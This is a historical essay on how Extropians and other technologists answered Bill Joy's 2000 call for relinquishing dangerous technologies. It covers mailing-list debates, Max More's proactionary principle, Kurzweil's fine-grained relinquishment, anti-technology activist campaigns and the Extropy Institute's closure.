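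Joy considered two alternatives to stopping and rejected both. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Drexler's active shield might malfunction, as immune systems do, and attack the biosphere. Joy thought any shield against these technologies would be at least as dangerous to develop as the threat. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, by which he meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by no longer seeking some of the knowledge behind them.

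Joy cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons because they were hard to invent but easy to copy. The decision shows that a powerful country can give up a technology out of self-interest, though germ weapons had no commercial customers. Joy wanted compliance checked by a system "similar to that for biological weapons" but on an unprecedented scale, covering laboratories and cyberspace, with new protection for trade secrets. Scientists would swear an oath and report violators. The verification plan was the weakest part of the essay, because the treaty he used as a model had no inspectors, and he left the Soviet cheating out of the main text. He did admit that verification becomes harder the more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

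He was also vague about what to give up. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies and thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good, which suggests he would give up only a few. But he also questioned perpetual economic growth and the pursuit of near immortality, so he may have had much more in mind. When Garreau asked how he would personally stop the progression, Joy talked about Sun's struggle to be an ethical innovator, then stopped, saying "I'm trailing off here."

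### "Luddites are everywhere!"

The first person to raise the essay at any length on the Extropian list liked it. On 13 March Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, recommended it as thoughtful and informed, though "quite anti-extropian", and predicted that most of humanity would share Joy's view once the issues were better known. Someone who had not yet read it replied that there were two ways for humanity to end. Gray goo or an engineered plague could kill everyone, and Extropians opposed that as much as Joy did. But people might also change until they were no longer biological, and most Extropians accepted that. Some, like Moravec, would not even mind if robots replaced humans entirely, since they regarded the robots as our children. The writer suspected that resistance to such successors was "mindless genetic programming talking". Part of the quarrel with Joy was therefore about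 which futures were bad, and no estimate of risk could have settled it. (The same writer considered a joke about vi but admitted to composing the message in it.)

Clark (2000) started the best-known thread that night with *Luddites are everywhere!*, a short post that dismissed the essay as standard Luddite material and found it sad to see such an attitude "in the very heart of Silicon Valley". Neither Clark nor Michael Lorrey gave a counterargument. Lorrey's whole reply was that Joy, then 45, must be in his dotage.

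Less than an hour and a half after Clark's post, the programmer Hal Finney sent a long reply that did engage with the essay. He began with the robots. He thought Moravec, "who is no economist", had overlooked comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is worse at everything can gain by specializing and trading. This answer is incomplete, because trade can benefit both sides without earning the weaker side enough to live on, and Moravec's humans starved because they could not pay for land and energy. On gray goo, Finney wrote that the list had debated it at length and found it hard to design a kind that comparable technology could not defeat. He was less confident in the list's thread on Freitas's paper.

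Finney's central objection was that Joy had shown the stakes were enormous but had hardly tried to show how likely the disasters were. He also objected that Joy had not counted the people who would suffer and die in poor countries if growth stopped, or the dangers of monitoring everyone. Finney drew on the example of the Y2K computer bug. Tim May, a Usenet writer, had spent 1999 signing his messages about the bug with the line "It's not the odds, it's the stakes." After the new year passed quietly, Finney, who admitted that he too had been fooled, concluded that the odds mattered after all. He was right that high stakes cannot justify every sacrifice when nobody has examined the odds, but he offered no odds of his own, and Y2K was a poor example. Programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the quiet outcome is weak evidence of what would have happened without the repairs.

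He then said that if Joy, a millionaire, wanted to end economic growth, Joy should give away his wealth and try subsistence farming in Zaire. The next day Finney joked that Joy's project to network household appliances was running late because Joy feared an uprising of dishwashers and toasters.

Robin Hanson thought the essay was a sermon that would not persuade academics. He thought its force came from Joy's feeling that a person copied into a machine would no longer be human, and compared him to a "grumpy grandpa" who disapproves of the young and forgets how his own ancestors would have seen him. This criticism addresses Joy's worry about lost humanity but not the dangers of plagues and gray goo. Hanson did defend the use of Kaczynski, asking, "Why must a person who does evil things be wrong about everything?"

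Other members took Joy's side, at least in part. Ken Clements found the essay very well written and expected it to be "a watershed event" because it told the public that nanotechnology was real, though he did not believe anyone could stop the technology. A member who posted as Zero Powers claimed to be as much in favor of far-out technology as anyone on the list, but shared Joy's concern and doubted that Drexler's shields would work. Zero Powers thought Kurzweil's odds amounted to a coin toss between immortality and "global sterilization", and needed more convincing before taking that chance.

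Pruitt, who rarely posted, had a different fear. In *The future doesn't need us* (2000), Pruitt worried that Joy's essay would become a "marketing slick" for "the statist crowd", and so about what Joy's readers might do with political power. By early 2001 another member was proposing the slogan "Luddites = Death" and mentioning Joy by name.

In June, *Wired* gave about ten pages of its July issue to responses from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) describes expecting them to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here" and being disappointed that most were favorable. Even supporters of technology such as the novelist Bruce Sterling praised Joy for speaking up. The magazine's editors chose what to print, so the selection may not represent all readers, but it suggests that the list's reaction was unusual even among people who read *Wired*. *Responses to Joy in Wired* also predicts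 that every interest group will demand that something be relinquished, and professes eagerness to see what Greenpeace and the Moral Majority will pick.

Brian Atkins was more relaxed, because he thought *Wired*'s readers had only caught up with where the Extropian list was in about 1995. Joy had anticipated this response in his essay. He wrote that people who knew about the dangers kept telling him his worries were nothing new, and he answered that "knowing is not a rationale for not acting".

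### Max More: unworkable and unethical

Max More formally replied to Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, dated 7 May 2000. He commended Joy's courage but accused him of a "public show of ignorance". The accusation was partly false. More wrote that, apart from attending the 1989 conference, Joy showed no sign of having read anyone devoted to these issues, but Joy had quoted Drexler at length, described two of his books and explained why Drexler founded Foresight. More also mistakenly placed Moravec, rather than Searle, in the hotel bar.

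More's first argument was that relinquishment could not work. He said that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. Forcing people to comply would turn "utopian fantasy" into "frightening dystopia". He also made the race argument, which Drexler had made more carefully in 1986. The nuclear example is weaker than More supposed, because only about eight countries had the weapons by 2000, though many others could have built them. This limited spread helps Joy's case only a little, since nuclear weapons need rare materials and he said the new technologies would not.

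More's second argument was that relinquishment would be wrong. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Aging and disease kill people every day, and we accept these deaths only because they have always been with us.
2. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and related fields could prevent most of them.
3. Giving up those fields would therefore condemn people whom the technology would have saved.
4. Anyone who chooses to give them up shares responsibility for the deaths.

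This is the cost-of-delay argument, and More's version seems to be the first full one in these circles. Finney had made a shorter version about the poor in March, and More extended it to everybody, since everybody ages. He said he too worried about human extinction and saw it happening every day, "one by one", through aging and death, which he called a "serial extinction". In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), the press release he sent out on 18 May, he repeated his charge that holding back would mean "unforgivable lassitude and complicity in the face of entropy and death". In June, Atkins appealed to self-interest, arguing that any rational person, however rich, should want to push the research ahead, because otherwise "they are likely to find themselves dead".

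Around 2000, a little under 1 percent of the world's people died each year. If the new technologies would have saved all of them, an assumption generous to More, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of roughly eight or nine percent of the population. Counting only people already alive, the delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that many percentage points. If Leslie's 30 percent estimate was about right, removing a third of the danger would lower it by ten points, enough to justify the delay. More's ethical argument against a temporary halt therefore depends on his practical argument that a halt would hardly reduce the danger.

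The argument is stronger against a permanent halt, because everyone now living would eventually die of something the technology might have cured. Whether that is as bad as extinction depends on whether future people count. The phrase "serial extinction" leaves out the children who take people's places when they die one by one. Max More also assumed that Joy wanted to end all three fields, but Joy might have accepted less.

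More went further, writing that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he argued, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra in support. For someone who holds this view, no evidence about risk could decide the question in Joy's favor. The view also fits poorly with the argument from aging, which relies on the idea that staying alive matters enormously. More is entitled to risk his own survival for progress, but the choice he was discussing would have risked everyone's.

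He nevertheless agreed with Joy that AI could be dangerous. He ranked "runaway artificial intelligence" with nanotechnology as a serious danger and thought it had received less attention, perhaps because AI seemed to get further away with each step toward it. He wrote that transhumanists had already discussed "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI" but had to keep working on the problem, and he wanted "more thought" about ways to limit it. His main remedy was for people to merge with the machines, and he believed that the faster they absorbed each advance, the lower the risk of a runaway. He did not explain why people improving themselves gradually would keep up with a machine that was improving on its own.

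### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil had first alarmed Joy, and he still agreed with much of Joy's diagnosis. In *Promise and Peril*, published that October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies impossible. But he disagreed with Joy about what to give up. Kaczynski would have renounced all technology, and Joy, as Kurzweil read him, would renounce whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up only specific dangerous practices.

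Kurzweil took two examples of narrow bans from the nanotechnologists. One was Foresight's rule against replication in a natural environment. The other was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, which Merkle's broadcast architecture would keep on a secure central server. Kurzweil added regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance, and he acknowledged that the surveillance would threaten privacy. In his letter to *Wired*, he said that the narrow bans would buy time to develop defenses, but he did not claim that they were sufficient.

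Kurzweil argued that nobody could relinquish a whole field such as nanotechnology, which was simply the result of thousands of unconnected projects making things smaller. To show how tightly technology's benefits and dangers are bound together, he quoted "one observer", who again turned out to be Kaczynski. But if they are so tightly bound, his own proposal of fine-grained relinquishment becomes harder to carry out, because someone has to separate the dangerous practices from the rest. That was probably possible for free-roaming replicators, since manufacturers had little use for them. Like Kurzweil, More accepted fine-grained relinquishment, but he warned that reckless developers "will refuse even this". The novelist Vernor Vinge, also writing in *Wired*, liked Kurzweil's idea of granularity but thought that bans were probably bad if the people enforcing them had to keep the forbidden technology.

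Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses can keep up, putting their damage at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers. He knew that these viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case because people would respond far more vigorously to something lethal. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because programmers improved their defenses through repeated failures after which they could restore their files, whereas deaths from a plague cannot be reversed.

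### The argument about knowledge

Other critics questioned Joy's foresight. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. In remarks that appear in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that if we cannot judge old inventions with hindsight, we can hardly judge new ones in advance. This is a fair objection to banning a long list of technologies, but people do not need to weigh every harm and benefit to recognize a machine that could destroy the biosphere. Dertouzos also doubted that faster chips would make machines smarter. Davies made the same point in *Letters to the Editor* in *Wired*, arguing that AI researchers lacked understanding more than computing power. That was reasonable in 2000, though AI's progress since then has depended heavily on computing power.

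In June, Finney sent the list an article, in *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), which argued that research bans would need "a global police state even to fail plausibly". It cited a British law of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. German missiles later hit London, but no British missiles hit Germany. The example counts against a ban in only one country, but Joy did not want that kind of ban.

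The critics, with Drexler's help, gave solid reasons to doubt that Joy's treaty could work. They did much less to answer his objection to shields. More and Kurzweil both called for better defenses, but neither explained why the defenses would be safer than the weapons. Freitas did work out how a defense against gray goo might operate, but he concluded by calling for a moratorium of his own.

Joy's warning that a few people with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe was most urgent in biology, where it got the least attention. He had called an engineered plague his major concern with genetic engineering, but More declined to discuss the field because he considered it "an insignificant danger" next to nanotechnology and AI, and gave no reason. Finney was more careful, and complained in June that Joy had lumped together three different problems: nanotechnology was mainly open to misuse,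 biotechnology to accidents that spread by themselves, and AI posed the subtler difficulty of living with minds superior to our own. He thought biological weapons were probably an even greater danger than biological accidents, but said Joy "couldn't have stirred up much fear" with them because they were not new. Kurzweil took them seriously, and expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he acknowledged that the broadcast architecture was impossible in biology, so the best example of his fine-grained approach did not apply to the nearest danger.

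In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people, and the US Department of Health and Human Services put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Kurzweil called this "extremely dangerous" and, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005), wanted the government to take the data down. On 17 October he and Joy published *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) in the *New York Times*, calling the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". In a passage that Boing Boing (2005) reproduced, they argued that making and releasing the virus from its sequence would be easier than building an atomic bomb from its design, because the virus requires no plutonium or enriched uranium.

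Kurzweil and Joy asked scientific organizations to agree internationally to limit such publications, and they called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against biological viruses, the Foresight Institute reported in *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*. Each had moved toward the other's position. Kurzweil now wanted to restrict a piece of knowledge, and Joy, who had dismissed shields in 2000, wanted a crash program to build one. The proposed restriction was narrow, as Kurzweil preferred, covering only the publication of certain sequences. But it came late, since anyone with an internet connection could already download this sequence, and Joy himself had written in 2000 that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied.

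## The Extropy Institute's campaign against neo-Luddites, 2000 to 2006

Joy spoke only for himself, but other critics of technology had money and an organization. In 1999 activists founded the Turning Point Project, a nonprofit created solely to design and run newspaper advertisements. It bought full pages in the *New York Times* on species extinction, genetic engineering, industrial farming, economic globalization and "megatechnology". Its supporters grew from more than 50 organizations to about 80 by September 2000, ranging from the Rainforest Action Network to a watchdog of the public relations industry. Salon's *Techno-dystopia* (2000) put the cost of the past year's campaign at $1 million. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, complained to the newspaper's publisher that answering one of the ads would cost $81,000, the price of a full page, and that its advertising budget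 didn't have that much money.

### What the critics wanted

The ad that caught the Extropians' attention ran on 28 August 2000 under the headline "Techno-Utopianism". It described a "terrifying new generation of technologies", from eugenics to robotics, and asked, "When did we okay these?" It also asked whether people should vote on technology, since technology might matter more than whom they elect. Jerry Mander, who wrote much of the copy, told Salon that corporations could do as they liked "until a bunch of people are dead". He regretted the loss of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on the consequences of new technologies until it lost its funding in the mid-1990s. Proving a product safe would not have answered these complaints, because they were about who decides and who profits. But Mander was also concerned about safety, and thought people should assume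 a technology "guilty until proven innocent".

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, replied the next day in *Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again*. He pointed out that the ad blamed cars for pollution without mentioning the manure that had filled cities before them. He argued that voting on technology would replace the free choices of a market with special-interest politics, in which candlemakers would lobby against electric light. His warning about lobbying is fair, but markets give a choice only to the buyer, and people who never bought a car still breathed the exhaust. Bailey concluded that the group's ideas were "far more noxious and destructive than the various things they inveigh against". This plainly ranks skeptics above technology as a danger, though Bailey never joined the Extropy Institute, and the things he had in mind included pesticides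 and nuclear power as well as robots.

The critics stated their demands more fully at a teach-in at Hunter College in New York on 24 and 25 February 2001. Their newsletter, Genetic Crossroads, announced 40 speakers and 25 workshops, and the organizers counted some 1,400 registrants. Mander wanted to bring the anti-globalization protesters of Seattle together with "the leading critics of technologies, luddites if you will". Bailey attended and reported on the event for Reason in *Rebels Against the Future*, an article that shares its title with Kirkpatrick Sale's book. Richard Hayes, who ran a group concerned with human genetics, called for immediate worldwide bans on reproductive cloning and on changing genes that people pass to their children, and for effective regulation of all other human genetic technology. Jeremy Rifkin repeated his call for a moratorium on genetically modified organisms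 and wanted an end to patents on genes, cells and organisms. He also proposed a global tax on gene therapies and biotech drugs, with the proceeds going to poor countries. The tax would raise money only if such treatments were sold, so Rifkin evidently expected some of them to go ahead.

Other speakers went further, and some wanted economies built around local production. The activist Stephanie Mills wanted society to adopt the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious threat of harm justifies protective measures before the harm is fully proved. She took it to mean that new technologies are presumed guilty. Someone asked Martin Teitel, the director of the Council for Responsible Genetics, how a scientist could prove a crop safe without the field trials that the principle would forbid. According to Bailey, Teitel answered that it was politically difficult "to go around saying that I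 want to shut this science down". Teitel said it was safer to ask for proof of safety first, and that under that rule "they don't get to do it period". Bailey was a hostile reporter and Teitel was one speaker among forty, but if the quotations are accurate, at least one prominent critic was using precaution as a pretext.

Like his opponents, Hayes thought the other side was gaining ground. He warned that "a political and ideological movement" celebrating a "techno-eugenic posthuman future" was on the rise, and named *Reason* as one of its leaders.

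### Calls to organize

Bailey's article of August 2000 started the thread on the Extropian list in which Greg Burch warned that the opponents of science were better organized than its friends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first to respond, thought the Turning Point Project was the first antitechnology group aimed specifically at the Singularity, because it opposed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI together. He was not sure whether technologists should now work quietly or make all the noise they wanted, "since the Luddites already know about us". But he doubted that such people would have a decisive influence, and expected Congress and the public to take little notice of nanotechnology or AI until someone had built something. Bradbury (2000), in *LUDDITES*, passed on the address of the ads and called their sponsors good candidates for "Greg's worst nightmare".

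Burch had been researching the sponsors. Their president, Andrew Kimbrell, had spent eight years as policy director of Rifkin's foundation, and Burch found "LOTS of connections to Rifkin" among the others. He thought futurists such as Kurzweil and Moravec were addressing people who already agreed with them, whereas Joy and Rifkin were reaching people who had never opposed progress. Ross Finlayson was less worried. He predicted in his reply that a wealthy widow with no interest in the debate would take a pill to triple her lifespan as soon as she could. J. R. Molloy argued that Asian countries would carry on regardless, and that no government would give up a source of power because Luddites objected.

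Burch agreed with much of this. He compared human ingenuity to a river that people can channel but not dam, and thought that, with few exceptions, nobody could completely stop a technology that gave its users an advantage. He worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI would change the kind of power people had, and that opponents were starting to understand this as well as the Extropians did. If he was right that such technologies could rarely be stopped, opponents could at most delay them. That would be a catastrophe only to someone who accepted the argument that delay should be judged by how many people die waiting.

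Bailey's account of the teach-in appeared on 28 February 2001, and Max More sent it to the list in full the same day. More (2001) added only a few lines in *ENTROPIAN ALERT! Another warning for us to organize*, calling the speakers "anti-extropians". He hoped to have Bailey speak at the institute's next conference, but said that paying for a trip from the East Coast "could be a problem if we don't get corporate sponsorship". Burch was right about organization, since the other side had just spent a million dollars on advertising.

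The institute had begun defining itself against opponents before Joy or the Turning Point Project appeared. According to Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, the institute promised in the introduction to its 1997 conference to protect the future from people "seeking to hold us back", and listed fundamentalists, anti-biotech activists, extreme environmentalists, postmodernists and a "growing wave of Luddites". Eric Drexler gave that year's keynote and a talk called "How to be Cautious and Conservative". The introduction to the 1999 conference named no enemies, and the organizers wanted debates between conflicting views on whether people should live longer at all.

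### Extro-5

The fifth conference, Extro-5, met in San Jose from 15 to 17 June 2001, and this time the institute described it as part of a strategy "to mount a cultural counter-offensive". In the introduction, the institute complained of "enemies of the deep changes" that biotechnology and computing would bring, and said their messages ranged from "innocently mistaken to ethically abhorrent". It quoted a bioethicist who wanted to make longevity research "socially despicable", so at least some of the hostility was real. It also acknowledged that AI, nanotechnology and bioengineering "do have dangers", and promised to listen carefully to people who felt overwhelmed.

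The program was less combative than the introduction. One of the four panels was about overcoming the resistance of "bioconservatives and technophobes", with Burch billed as "Luddite Tracker", and one talk introduced a new campaign. Four talks were about online privacy. Another panel discussed how to make superhuman AI friendly, and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was one of the sponsors. Bailey reported from San Jose in Reason's *Live from Extro-5* that Joy was much on people's minds. Kurzweil told the audience how he had opened a debate with Joy by reading a fake press release in which Sun Microsystems promised to stop improving its computers, to save the human race. But when Bailey asked the 150 or so participants how many had heard of the precautionary principle, fewer than ten raised their hands. People who saw skeptics as the main threat to humanity's future would surely have known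 the skeptics' best-known idea, so most participants apparently didn't share a few leaders' preoccupation with these opponents.

### The Progress Action Coalition

The new campaign was the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act. The artist Natasha Vita-More directed it, and had founded it with More, Burch, the computer security consultant Harvey Newstrom and E. Shaun Russell. Vita-More (2001), in *ANNOUNCE*, told the list that Pro-Act would answer anti-biotechnology groups and others who obstructed "our speedway to superlongevity". She called a growing worldwide fear "a source of danger to the very value of progress itself". While preparing her talk, she had spoken with key figures at Greenpeace, the Green Party and Rifkin's foundation, and with heads of groups tied to the Turning Point Project. Angelica reported from the conference that Pro-Act intended to take on all of them, along with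 Bill Joy and the people then protesting at a biotechnology convention in San Diego.

During the questions, Robert Bradbury said opponents had "the blood of billions of people" on their hands and asked them, "what if you're wrong?" The audience applauded. A psychiatrist from the cryonics organization Alcor advised the critics to get into therapy. Burch said conflict was unavoidable because Extropian autonomy was "fundamentally incompatible" with the limits that both cultural conservatives and progressives wanted. Vita-More was much milder. She told Angelica that Pro-Act did not want to "point a harsh finger", and that worries about corporate takeover, modified foods, environmental toxins and control of "our genetic future" were often "valid to a degree". Of the founders, she came closest to recognizing that some critics were asking about power and consent, though she thought they relied more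 on ideology and fear than on knowledge.

The opponents had some political strength. Bailey warned the conference that environmentalists and abortion opponents were jointly backing a bill against human cloning, which he expected to block stem-cell research too. The House passed a later version that July, but the Senate never did. In August, President Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines.

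Vita-More explained to a newcomer that Pro-Act would map the opposing groups, gather reliable information for and against each technology, and publicly correct exaggerated claims. Political advocacy was "not a central aim", and she preferred to change minds through culture, starting with an email list and a website. Michael Lorrey, who had once attributed Joy's essay to dotage, had more aggressive plans. He wanted campus chapters like those of the environmental groups, and a fundraising list built by renting the names of technology magazines' subscribers and removing anyone who also subscribed to a green or fundamentalist magazine. He put the cost at $10 to $20 per thousand names. Lorrey (2001), in *Building ProAct's donor list*, also proposed publicity stunts: a "Clone-in" at which geneticists would break an anti-cloning law, a cyborg rights rally, and a "seed liberation" in which activists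 would scatter genetically modified seeds in the wild so that humanity "enjoys their benefits and cannot avoid them". The seed plan would likely have strengthened the case of the Turning Point Project, which had asked when anyone had okayed these technologies.

Doubts about the campaign began before the launch. On 9 June Lorrey called the Luddites a "HUGE threat" and said it was useless to dream about the future "when you are living in a concentration camp". Newstrom replied that many people agreed on the need to respond and pointed him to Pro-Act. Samantha Atkins mocked the concentration camp remark as purple prose, and warned against inflating the problem "out of proportion" and rushing to do something without knowing what. Less than two weeks after the conference, Atkins found only a one-page website without links, asked what the plan was, and offered to help.

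Lorrey himself gave the harshest verdict ten months later, writing in April 2002 that Pro-Act had "achieved absolutely nothing so far". As far as he could tell, it had little or no budget, had published no position papers, had attracted no attention from the enemy, and had never answered his offers to volunteer. Newstrom, one of the founders, agreed "100%", saying that everyone was overworked and that nearly all their activities amounted to "spin-doctoring" through websites, mailing lists and interviews. By November, according to *Info for Betterhumans* (Vita-More 2002), Pro-Act was studying the transhumanist groups themselves and planning a public relations guide for businesses. The surviving messages show little influence beyond one newcomer who welcomed the launch. He was already planning a website to promote life extension, and he called Pro-Act a spur to get on with it.

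Lorrey made his complaint during a discussion that turned to assassination. He had asked the list what acts each member would commit, and "under what circumstances, to save the human race from luddism". Lorrey insisted that the question was rhetorical and that he was proposing nothing. But he also estimated a more than 90 percent chance that Luddite control of the future would kill half the human race. If opponents were killing billions of people, as Bradbury had said to applause, violence against them would start to look like self-defense.

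Newstrom rejected this. He held that nobody may use force against people who have not used it first. He also asked whether Lorrey was counting deaths that would not otherwise occur, or only deaths that a treatment not yet invented could have prevented. He argued that losing theoretical gains could not justify an attack, and that suicide bombers also reasoned that they had no other choice. A few days later he added that Luddites were trying to save lives too. Lorrey (2002) answered that anyone who lobbied for laws against cryonics, nanomedicine or cloning was using the government's force "to permanently kill people". Lorrey had a point about cryonics, since people had already paid to be frozen, but nanomedicine did not exist. Newstrom's distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them also weakens milder forms of the cost-of-delay argument, because failing to speed up a cure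 is usually a lesser wrong than killing.

### The summit against *Beyond Therapy*

The institute's next opponent was a government body, the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had set up under the physician and ethicist Leon Kass. In *Beyond Therapy*, published in October 2003, the council asked what people might lose by using biotechnology to have better children, perform better, stay young or feel happier, rather than to heal. The report was more an ethical inquiry than a policy paper. Conservatives also worried about safety and consent. *Why Conservatives Care About Biotechnology*, published in The New Atlantis, pointed to the deformities and early deaths of cloned animals, and asked when it could ever be safe to experiment on "a child-to-be with no say in the matter".

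The Extropy Institute responded with the Vital Progress Summit, held entirely online from 15 to 29 February 2004. Well-known participants wrote opening statements. Vita-More (2004), in *Nominate/Suggest Catalysts for VP Summit!*, explained that about 30 invited "Catalysts" were to bring these writers good ideas from an open workshop and help edit the results. The listed speakers included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the biologist Aubrey de Grey, Christine Peterson of Foresight, and Robert Freitas, who four years earlier had called for a moratorium on foraging replicators. The press release, Extropy Institute (2004), called *Beyond Therapy* "ultraconservative" and accused "anti-biotech activists and Luddites" of using the precautionary principle to turn people against science.

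Kurzweil, one of the summit's leading voices, was gloomier than its publicity. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) repeated his warning about engineered pathogens and called unfriendly AI "the most daunting challenge of all". He also promised that technology would reverse aging and make people's bodies and brains far more capable, but he did not address the report's question of what they might lose. He argued instead with Joy and with the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who thought that people had enough technology already. Kurzweil wrote that banning whole fields would drive them underground, so society's highest priority should be to keep defenses ahead of misuse. He thought the technologies were extremely dangerous, and he opposed the skeptics largely because he expected their remedy to make the danger worse.

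In Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), the organizers promised a reply to the precautionary principle, a statement of values to counter *Beyond Therapy*, a collection of links and, later, teaching materials for schools and colleges. Only the reply to the precautionary principle attracted noticeable attention afterward. The institute scheduled a second summit for the winter of 2005, but its later list of achievements mentions only the first.

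### Two principles for deciding under uncertainty

Max More wrote that reply, the proactionary principle, after the summit, and by May 2004 the longevity website Fight Aging! was circulating his short version. The site's *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) introduced it as an answer to abuse of the precautionary principle by "anti-biotech, luddite groups". In *The Proactionary Principle*, More offered seven clauses as a draft for public comment.

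He compared them with two well-known statements of precaution, the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread statement. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Scientists, lawyers and activists wrote the Wingspread statement at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998.

| Proactionary principle, version 1.0 | Wingspread statement | Rio Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The freedom to innovate is valuable, so whoever proposes a restriction carries the burden of proof. | Whoever proposes the activity carries the burden of proof. | Does not assign the burden. |
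| 2. Judge risks by the available science, not popular perception, and allow for common biases. | Take measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. | A lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures. |
| 3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones. | No ranking. | No ranking. |
| 4. Treat technological and natural risks alike, and count a technology's benefits in full. | No mention of natural risks or benefits. | No mention of natural risks or benefits. |
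| 5. Count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology, and the risks of its substitutes. | Examine all the alternatives, including no action. | Measures must be cost-effective. |
| 6. Restrict only if harm is both significantly probable and severe. Discount harms that people can adapt to, and keep the restriction in proportion. | Any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough. | The threat must be serious or irreversible. |
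| 7. Among restrictions, favor intelligent life over other species, human health over purely environmental harm, and immediate, more certain or irreversible threats over their opposites. | No ranking. | No ranking. |

More argued that the precautionary principle assumes the worst case, distracts people from natural dangers, treats regulation as harmless, ignores benefits and shifts the burden of proof. He also objected that it departs from the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they could have foreseen. These are good objections to the version that Mills and Teitel defended. As More observed, following it strictly would have prevented the use of chlorinated water and X-rays. The objections are weaker against the Rio version, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and requires measures to be cost-effective. His appeal to the common law also fails for accidents that kill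 everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

More treated the Wingspread statement less fairly. The statement said that cause and effect need not be "fully" established, but his quotation dropped "fully", although he considered versions with that word "less drastic". He also left out its last two sentences, which require a review of the alternatives and an open, democratic process that includes the people affected. He soon included similar duties in his own principle. Version 1.2, published as *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), required decision-makers to consider the interests of all affected parties and all reasonable alternatives, "including no action", and to set a date for reviewing their decision.

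The crop in the question to Teitel shows where the two principles differ. Suppose a company has engineered an insect-resistant crop that would earn farmers $50 million a year, but the new gene might spread to a wild relative and create a weed that causes $1 billion in losses. A fenced trial would reveal the problem, but it would cost $5 million and delay planting by two years, which would lose another $100 million if the crop were safe.

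Under Wingspread, the possible weed is a threat of harm, so the company has to take precautions and show that the crop is safe. If the trial counts as too risky, the company can never get the evidence, which is the problem Teitel described. A more reasonable reader would accept the fenced trial as the precaution. Under More's principle, the people who want the trial have to show that it is worth the delay. If everyone knows that the chance of a weed is 2 percent, the expected loss is $20 million, and spending about $100 million to avoid it is not worthwhile. At 20 percent, the expected loss is $200 million and the trial is worthwhile. The break-even point is about 10 percent. Rio leads to much the same answer, because at 2 percent the precaution costs five times what it saves and so is not cost-effective.

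Wingspread and More's first clause conflict when nobody knows the chance of harm, which is usually why people want a trial. Wingspread then favors waiting, while More's clause favors planting. More had criticized his opponents for shifting the burden of proof, but his clause shifts it to the critics, who would have to prove the danger without the trial that could reveal it. By the time evidence came from farmers' fields, the gene might have spread irreversibly.

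His rankings work less well for the largest dangers. In 2004 hostile AI and gray goo were hypothetical, distant and uncertain, so his third and seventh clauses would have put them near the bottom of any list, although they were also irreversible. In the short statement of the principle, More recommends measures in proportion to both "the probability and magnitude of impacts", and by that standard these two dangers might belong near the top. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive in 2004 amounts to more than six million expected deaths. In his reply to Joy, More had named runaway AI as a serious danger, but he wrote the principle with pesticides and modified crops in mind.

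Max More kept revising the Proactionary Principle. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) expanded its seven clauses to ten and reported that he was halfway through a book based on it. He reduced it to one sentence in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*: "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." Kevin Kelly, who had bet Kirkpatrick Sale that technology would not wreck the world, took up the principle on his website, The Technium, where he stressed that doing nothing also has hidden harms.

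### The institute closes

On 3 May 2006, Vita-More (2006) told members in *ANNOUNCE* that the Extropy Institute was shutting down. The board had voted unanimously and considered the mission "essentially completed". Extropy Institute's *Next Steps*, the web version of her letter, lists the institute's work: the magazine, the *Principles*, five conferences, the mailing lists, many media appearances and the 2004 summit. It leaves out Pro-Act. The board wanted to concentrate on promoting the proactionary principle, which Vita-More hoped would help by "bridging the growing gap between conservative views and progress-oriented views", whereas Burch had insisted that conflict was unavoidable.

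A former board member gave a less flattering reason for the closure in a report for the Lifeboat Foundation, writing that the institute had "little financial support" and was too far ahead of its time. Bailey, who disclosed that his car's license plate read "EXTROPY", was kinder in Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes*. He took it as a sign of success that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea.

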